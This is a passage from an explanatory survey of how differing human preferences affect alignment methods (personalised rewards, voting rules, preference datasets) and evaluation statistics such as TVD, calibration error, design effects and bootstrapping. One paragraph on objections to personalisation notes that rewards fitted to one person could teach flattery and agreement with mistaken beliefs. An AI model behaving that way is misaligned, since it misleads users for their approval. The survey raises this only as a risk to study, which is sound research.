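| Inferred types, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types, with plentiful data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but the models trained on known types still did much better. In a second test, the researchers simulated people from four countries using national opinion polls. EM-DPO's accuracy averaged 73.5% across the countries, compared with 73.0% for a single model and 74.0% for models trained on people whose countries were known. There was little to gain because each simulated person drew answers from their country's overall distribution, which leaves out any lasting differences between people in the same country.

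When a developer knows something about users, the model can give different groups different responses. If half of the users value only response A and half value only response B, any single policy satisfies people half of the time on average, while giving each group the response it values satisfies everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that extends the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single choice was 1.08 times as good as what the method provided, compared with 1.28 times for a method that ignored groups. But if group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than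 with one policy for all. Demographic details have only a weak effect on labels, which suggests that broad groups such as age and gender may often be poor guides to preferences too.

A finer approach gives each person a reward of their own. Since few people supply enough choices to train a whole reward model, most methods described in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) combine shared factors with personal weights:

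r_i(a) = w_i1 φ_1(a) + … + w_id φ_d(a).

The model learns the factors φ, which might correspond to brevity or warmth, from everyone's data. Only the d weights for person i have to be estimated from her own choices, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that such methods can do this from a handful of preferences. This is a form of partial pooling, like the annotator-specific models for words and labels.

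### Choosing a voting rule openly

If everyone must get the same model, its developers can choose a voting rule instead of defaulting to the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) considers a rule that selects a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the three-response example, this rule always picks A, whether or not C is included. If three equal groups instead ranked the responses A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, each response would lose to another by two to one, and the rule would give each a probability of one third.

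Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the lowest any method can achieve, even when the tuned model must stay close to the original. This makes it safer than RLHF in the worst case, but not better for every population. For the first population in the earlier table, it would choose A, which has an average value of 0.55, over B, which has 0.945.

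### Datasets that record who prefers what

Most of these remedies depend on data that older preference datasets lack. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) releases Community Alignment, a dataset meant to supply that data, with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper compares it with HH-RLHF and the 2024 dataset PRISM.

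| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Identifies who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

At least ten people answered some of the same prompts, so researchers can test for lasting differences between annotators' choices by shuffling their names within each prompt. Annotators chose among four responses, which satisfies one condition of the theorem on three-way choices. But they wrote every prompt after the first in each conversation, so the later responses they saw may well be related to their tastes, which would break another condition.

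Recording which annotator made each choice is not enough if the responses they choose between are too alike. Someone who wants a religious reply to a message about bereavement can't express that preference when all the options are secular. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they preferred. When they sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%, and the Community Alignment dataset uses this method.

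They also tested whether a model could learn a chosen set of values from each kind of data. Models fine-tuned on the usual samples beat the original model about as often as expected by chance, while those fine-tuned on the more varied samples beat it about 70% to 90% of the time. A language model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the test shows that varied responses make preferences easier to learn, but not that users would be more satisfied.

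The PRISM dataset gives some idea of how well a pooled reward works for individuals. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on the choices of 1,113 people predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors could come from lasting differences between people, inconsistent choices or weaknesses in the reward model, and we can't tell from this figure alone how much each contributes.

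### Objections to personalisation

A reward fitted to one person's choices will reflect whatever that person prefers, including flattery and agreement with mistaken beliefs. If a user prefers harmful answers, training on that reward could teach the model to give them. A developer could personalise tone and length while keeping common standards for accuracy and safety, but someone must decide which qualities to personalise, and people will disagree about that too.

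Personalisation also requires information that people may not want to share. A chatbot could tell poorer students about the Pell Grant without troubling richer ones, but only if it knew or guessed their families' incomes. If it guessed wrong, a student could miss advice that a single policy for everyone might have included.

In practice, it can also be hard to train a reward model to predict what a particular person will prefer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs responses of similar general quality that differ in how well they meet a particular user's needs, and finds that leading reward models struggle to pick the better one for that user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to predict people's ratings of personalised responses, and their predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. That figure is hard to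 interpret because the trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. Ideally the user would rate the responses herself, since one that suits her may deserve a low rating from everybody else.

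## How should a model be evaluated when people differ?

If 60% of people's pooled completions of "At breakfast she always drinks" are "tea", it could be because each person says "tea" 60% of the time, or because 60% of people always say "tea" and the rest never do. A model that says "tea" 60% of the time matches the pool in both cases. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model is for, but most published scores for next-word answers measure only this match.

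### Scoring against the pooled answers

Ilia and Aziz compared the Provo answers with three models, all now old: GPT-2, BLOOM (a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022), and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of ChatGPT.

| Compared with people's answers | Average TVD |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, after further training on some of the Provo passages | 0.66 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT, asked forty times for one word | 0.76 |
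| ChatGPT, asked once for forty words | 0.82 |
| Two halves of the human answers, for comparison | 0.42 |

ChatGPT did worst, and its answers hardly varied when Ilia and Aziz repeated the question. They attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is plausible, but ChatGPT was also trained on different data from the other models and, unlike them, received an instruction with each context.

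To interpret the gap between 0.64 and 0.42, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of GPT-2's distributions with samples of human answers. They had to replace about 60% of them before the scores looked like those between two groups of people. Synonyms don't explain the gap, since a similar one remained when they grouped words by meaning or by part of speech.

### Why two halves of the same answers differ

The human figure of 0.42 compares two groups drawn from the same forty people, and most of it can come from chance. Two small samples overlap less when the answers are more varied. If two groups of twenty people answer independently, and twenty words are equally likely to continue a sentence, the expected TVD between the groups is 0.51. If the only possible answers are "tea" and "coffee", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.12.

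The split-half figure is therefore a rough noise floor, and a model's score means little without it. The figure can't show whether people differ, and a model can score below it. If a model gave each of the twenty words exactly the right probability, its expected TVD from forty answers would be 0.26, about half the split-half figure of 0.51, because only the answers have sampling noise. In general, a perfect model's expected score lies between half the split-half figure and the whole of it, which for Provo is between 0.21 and 0.42.

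Sampling noise can also affect comparisons between models. Ilia and Aziz took far fewer samples from BLOOM than from GPT-2, which probably makes BLOOM's 0.61 look a little worse than it should. They also tested BLOOM on only a quarter of the contexts.

The noise also complicates their conclusion that GPT-2 performs poorly when many continuations are plausible. They base this on GPT-2 scoring worst in the contexts where the two human halves differed most. But the noise is also greatest in those contexts, so even a perfect model would show some of this pattern.

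### Why expected calibration error misleads

Researchers often check a model's probabilities with the expected calibration error (ECE). They take the most probable word in each context and sort the contexts into bins by that word's probability. In each bin, they compare the average probability with how often the word was correct. If the most probable word has a probability of 0.7 in each of a hundred contexts, it should be correct in about seventy of them. The ECE is the average gap across bins, so a lower ECE means better calibration.

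This calculation needs one correct word per context, which the next-word task doesn't have. Ilia and Aziz tried two substitutes.

| Word counted as correct | ECE of the human distribution | ECE of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The author's word | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| People's most common answer | 0.60 | 0.20 |

By either standard, GPT-2 looks better calibrated than the human answers it is meant to match. In the second row, this is because people's most common answer can be counted as correct even when many people gave a different one. In the bee sentence, 43% of people wrote "hive". If "hive" is the only correct answer, the human distribution gives the correct word a probability of only 0.43, so the error is 0.57. A model could remove the error by putting all its probability on "hive", but it would then be much less like people. In the first row, the correct words come from authors. GPT-2 learned to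 predict authors' choices, while the students in the Provo survey often chose different words.

A model can also have a low ECE despite large errors. Suppose a model gives its most probable word a probability of 0.6 in every context. In half of the contexts everyone writes that word, and in the other half only 20% of people do. The word matches 60% of all answers, so the ECE is zero if the researcher draws each correct word at random from people's answers. Yet the probability is wrong by 0.4 in every context. TVD would detect these errors because it compares the distributions over all words in each context.

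### Scoring whole texts

TVD works for single words because different people often write the same one. Two people asked for a story will almost never write the same story, so every story has a share of one and the TVD between any two groups is close to 1. Giulianelli and colleagues instead measured how far apart texts are. For each input they had at least five human texts, and they calculated three distances between pairs of texts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

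- The lexical distance is the proportion of words, or short runs of words, that don't match. "She drinks tea" and "she drinks coffee" contain six words in total and two of them don't match, so the distance is 0.33.
- The syntactic distance is calculated in the same way from parts of speech.
- The semantic distance compares embeddings of the texts.

"What Comes Next? Evaluating Uncertainty in Neural Text Generators Against Human Production Variability" measured how much two people's texts differ when responding to the same input, and compared this with how much two texts from a model differ. People varied most in dialogue, where "Fantastic, thank you!" and "I asked you first" could both answer "How is your day?", and much less when translating or simplifying a sentence. The models exaggerated the differences between tasks, varying too much in stories and dialogue and too little in translation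 and simplification. Popular ways of adjusting how a model samples its words had little effect on this mismatch.

A model could have the right amount of variety and still write about the wrong things, so Giulianelli and colleagues also measured the distances between human and model texts. Their design does not account for who wrote each text. If a dataset contained several texts by each person for the same prompt, a researcher could compare the distance between two texts by one person with the distance between texts by two people. A larger distance between people would suggest lasting differences, much as it does for labels when people agree with themselves more often than with each other.

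### Where newer work on next words stands

In *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned*, Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024) call the assumption that people's answers are draws from one distribution "strong but usually implicit". They found that GPT-2, RoBERTa and a small Pythia model gave most human answers far too little probability.

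In 2026, Jacobs and Grobol repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the sentences of Peelle and colleagues, which have at least 100 answers each. Larger models ordered people's answers more accurately, but all of them still gave too little probability to common answers. The best model gave a probability of around 0.25 to words that about 75% of people wrote. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, since the standard error of a 75% share from 100 answers is about four percentage points. The real gap may be even larger, because Jacobs and Grobol used the probability of an answer's first token. Other words can start with the same token, so its probability is at least as high as that of the whole word.

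Their paper also suggests that no single model is best at imitating people. Larger models matched people's next-word answers better than smaller ones did, but earlier studies found that larger models predict reading times less well. Nair and Oh found that, on four of six measures, even people's own next-word answers predicted reading times less well than GPT-2 did.

These 2026 papers used small models that are several years old, so they don't show how closely the strongest current models match people's answers. Training a model on people's answers can make it match them more closely, as it did with GPT-2 and Mistral in the Provo experiments.

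### Scoring a person's next answer

All the scores so far compare a model with a pool of answers, so a model that says "tea" 60% of the time gets the same score in world A as in world B. In world B, its TVD is 0 from the pool, but 0.4 from each tea-sayer and 0.6 from each coffee-sayer.

To distinguish the worlds, a researcher can give the model one of a person's answers and score its prediction of another. A convenient score is the usual loss, −log₂ q(w), in bits. A model that always uses the pooled shares has a loss of 0.74 bits when the answer is "tea" and 1.32 bits when it is "coffee", which averages 0.97 bits in either world. Using the person's first answer can reduce this average to zero in world B but doesn't reduce it in world A.

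The gain is the loss without the person's earlier answers minus the loss with them. The table shows the gain for an ideal model, which is given how the population varies but has to infer what each person is like from her answers. In World C, half of the people say "tea" with probability 0.4 and half with probability 0.8.

| Earlier answers from the person | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
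| 1 | 0 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 4 | 0 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Unlimited | 0 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.12 bits |

The last row measures heterogeneity. As in training, the largest possible gain is the average of KL(p_i ‖ p̄), here in bits. World C shows that real differences between people may produce only a tiny gain when the model has seen one earlier answer. A researcher who gives the model only one earlier answer per person could therefore wrongly conclude that people are much alike.

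A person's earlier answers can improve a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to that person. The model may learn from them that it should answer with one lower-case word, or that students favour familiar words. To control for this, evaluators can also test the model with a stranger's answers to the same earlier questions. If everyone shares one distribution and answers each question independently, a person's own answers are exactly as informative as a stranger's, so the expected difference in loss is zero for any model, however poor. A reliable advantage for the person's own answers is therefore evidence against the assumption. Finding no advantage is weaker evidence for it, because the model may have failed to use the information in the answers.

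The earlier answers should come from different contexts, and preferably from a different day, to limit the effects of memory and passing moods. The people in the test should not have supplied any training data.

The same score also measures how well a model adapts to a person, and it penalises models that adapt too readily. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to a person repeating their first answer. In world B its loss is only 0.15 bits. In world A, where people repeat themselves just 52% of the time, its loss is 1.67 bits, compared with 0.97 bits if it ignored the first answer.

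### Error bars when people answer many questions

A score also needs an error bar, and the usual formula treats every answer as independent. If n people give m answers each, the variance of the average score is larger than that formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here r is the correlation between the scores of two answers from the same person, after allowing for differences between the contexts. For yes-or-no answers to a repeated question, r is Var(p_i) divided by p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. With four answers per person, the design effect in world B is 4, so the earlier count of "tea" answers had a variance of 38.4 instead of 9.6.

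Provo's 470 participants gave about 227 answers each, about 106,700 in total. The published file can't be used to calculate r, the correlation between answers from the same person. But if r is only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 226 × 0.02, or about 5.5, and the data are equivalent to about 19,300 independent answers. If the word a model ranks as most probable matches 40% of people's answers, the standard error of that figure rises from 0.15 to 0.35 percentage points. Asking each participant for more words would help very little, because with this r one person's answers can never be equivalent to more than 1/r = 50 independent answers, or 23,500 for all 470 people.

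The formula applies to an average over many answers when the people are a random sample from a larger population, each person gives about the same number of answers, and any two answers from one person are about equally correlated. If some people answer far more than others, m should be the sum of the squares of each person's number of answers, divided by the total number of answers. For example, if one person gives 100 answers and fifty others give two each, the average number of answers per person is about 4, but m should be 51.

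The formula is unnecessary for a single Provo context, because each person answers once and the design effect is 1. If a researcher compares two models on the same answers, r should be the correlation between the differences in the models' scores. This may be much smaller, because someone who gives unusual answers lowers both scores. The formula is wrong if the researcher wants to describe only the people on a fixed panel, because differences between those people then add no uncertainty.

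The design effect also leaves out the choice of texts, and Provo has only 55 passages. If the share of matching answers typically varied by five percentage points between passages, the passages would contribute a standard error of 0.67 points, nearly twice the 0.35 that comes from the people. An estimate of how well a model predicts answers to new texts has to account for both sources of error.

### Resampling people instead of answers

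Bootstrapping can produce error bars without a formula for each score. The researcher draws a new sample from the data at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this a thousand times or more. The spread of the resulting scores estimates the uncertainty. To account for differences between people, the researcher should draw participants rather than individual answers. For Provo, that would mean drawing 470 participants with repeats and including all of a participant's answers each time that participant is drawn. Drawing passages at random as well would include the uncertainty about texts.

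When models are scored by total variation distance (TVD), the bootstrap works better for the difference between two models' scores than for one model's score. Resampling repeats some participants, which makes the resampled answers noisier and raises the TVD on average.

An influential approach to this problem ignores who gave each answer. In *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022) studied 6,393 pairs of an image and a label. Five annotators answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether each label fitted its image. Older bootstraps resampled the items but kept each item's answers fixed. Homan and colleagues resampled the items and then the answers within each item, so their results reflect the chance that five other people would have answered differently.

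This second step can miss possible answers when each item has only five responses. If all five people said "yes", every resample will also be unanimous, even though a sixth person might have said "no". The original data contained 2,487 items with a unanimous "yes", and the resampling estimate for a new sample was 2,692. Adding one imaginary vote for each option, to allow for answers that nobody had given, lowered the estimate to 1,868. The large gap between these estimates suggests that five answers are too few to determine how often people would agree.

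Homan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they treat the annotators of each item as independently chosen. They expect this to matter little when each annotator sees only a small part of a large dataset, and the design effect is indeed small if m and r are both small. But one of their examples shows how r could be large. Annotators disagreed about whether pictures showed muffins, perhaps because a muffin is a sweet cake in the United States and a flat bread in Britain. A British annotator who labelled fifty muffin pictures would apply the same meaning to all of them.

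*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when researchers ignore this. The study simulated a comparison between a good model and a worse one, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. The good model's answers were resampled human ratings, and the worse model's were resampled ratings with 30% altered at random. The study then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

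With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the score, resampling ratings separately within each conversation gave a p-value of 0.019, while resampling people across all conversations gave 0.045. When only 20% of the ratings were altered, resampling within conversations found a significant difference with 25,000 ratings, but resampling people did not find one even with 50,000. In another dataset, where groups of people had each rated a batch of twenty comments, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

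We would expect the direction of this result from the design effect, but the sizes may not apply to ordinary evaluations. Each simulated model consists of ratings from a random panel of people, so differences between panels add noise to the models' answers as well as to the human standard. A real model's answers wouldn't have that noise.

### More items or more annotators?

Someone with money for 1,000 ratings could buy one rating for each of 1,000 items or twenty ratings for each of fifty. For an average score, such as a model's mean quality, spreading the ratings over more items is usually better. If B is the total number of ratings and K the number per item, the variance of the average is

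(K × variance between items + variance within items) / B,

assuming that different people give all the ratings. The variance rises with K, so one rating per item is best unless new items are expensive. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* reached the same conclusion with real ratings: the 2024 paper found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two on each of n/2.

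More ratings per item can be better for comparisons with the whole distribution of answers because they lower the noise floor. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulation to test the trade-off between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. They fitted a statistical model to existing datasets, then generated answers for people and for two artificial models, one of which was 30% noise. The table shows the smallest budget they tried that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the number of ratings per item that worked best with that budget.

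| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Accuracy here means how often the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer. As the number of ratings per item grows, even a noisy model's most common answer tends to be the right one, so the better model loses its advantage. Total variation also takes the less common answers into account. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten may be necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the researcher divides them well among items.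 Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, report that even the few test sets with many separate answers per item don't have enough.

The recommended number of ratings per comment may leave too few comments in the test. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per comment, the test would contain about eight. That is enough in the simulation because the worse model is noisy in the same way on every comment. A real model might fail only on sarcasm, and eight comments could easily include no sarcastic ones.

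The simulation also treats answers to different items as independent, so it doesn't show how many different people should give the ratings. Suppose that r is 0.1 and the researcher buys ten ratings for each of 100 items. If 1,000 people give one rating each, the average is based on 1,000 independent ratings. If the same ten people rate everything, the design effect is 10.9, and the 1,000 ratings are only as informative as about 92 independent ones. In the later study by Pandita, Welty and colleagues, accounting for who gave each rating increased both the total number of ratings needed and the best number per item.

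Collecting one answer from each of many people is ideal for estimating the pool, but it makes it impossible to measure how well a model adapts to individuals. A survey meant to do both could ask most people for one answer and a smaller random group for many.

### Reweighting annotators to match a population

None of these methods helps if the annotators are the wrong people. If some groups are merely too small in the sample, a researcher can give their answers more weight, as pollsters do. A person in group s receives the weight

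w_s = (share of the population in group s) / (share of the annotators in group s).

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, describe a method for adjusting training data to match a target population. In their example, half the population is type A, who seldom call a tweet offensive, and half is type B, who do so more often. Two thirds of the annotators are type A and one third are type B. Dividing each type's share of the population by its share of the annotators gives weights of 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Since 1.5 is twice 0.75, the researcher can include each type B annotation twice.

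They simulated both types of annotator for 3,000 tweets and trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on the simulated annotations. For offensive language, an unbalanced group of annotators made the model's probabilities less accurate, and duplicating the type B annotations corrected nearly all of this. The F1 score for yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, so an evaluation that used only F1 would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, duplication clearly helped only on tweets that divided the annotators.

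The same weights can correct the human distribution used to evaluate a model, but they don't add information. Six type A annotations with weight 1 and three type B annotations with weight 2 have a total weight of 12, but the effective number of annotations is 8 by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw². A bootstrap should also resample a person's duplicated answers together, or the error bars will be too small.

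Eckman and colleagues stress that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used for the weights are related to people's answers. In their simulation, a person's type was the only source of differences. With real annotators, much of the variation seems to lie within demographic groups, so weighting by age or gender may change little. Weights also can't represent people who are missing from the sample. The Provo participants were between 18 and 50, so weighting their answers can't show how seventy-year-olds would respond.

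### Matching the score to the purpose

| What the model should do | Suitable score | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Give next words as often as a population does | TVD or average loss against the pooled answers, next to the split-half figure | Many answers per context, from representative people |
| Choose the label most people would choose | Accuracy against the most common label | Many items, with enough ratings to identify the most common label |
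| Write texts as varied as people's | Distances among human texts, among model texts and between the two | Several human texts for each prompt |
| Adapt to one person | Gain from her own earlier answers over a stranger's | Several answers from each identified person |
| Predict how hard a text is to read | Fit to reading times | Reading times from people who read the text |

A model can do well by one standard and badly by another. Someone who uses a model to estimate survey results needs the overall share of each answer to be right, and may not care whether the model can predict an individual's answers. A writing assistant that suggests "coffee" 40% of the time to someone who always drinks tea is a poor assistant, even if 40% of the population says "coffee". For a factual question, the model's answer should be judged against the fact, however people's answers are distributed.

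When a model has to serve several groups, an evaluation should report each group's score as well as the average. Suppose a model's average TVD is 0.50 for 90% of the population and 0.90 for everyone else. The average over all people is 0.54, which would look better than any model Ilia and Aziz tested. Yet the model's answers would have almost nothing in common with those of the remaining 10%.
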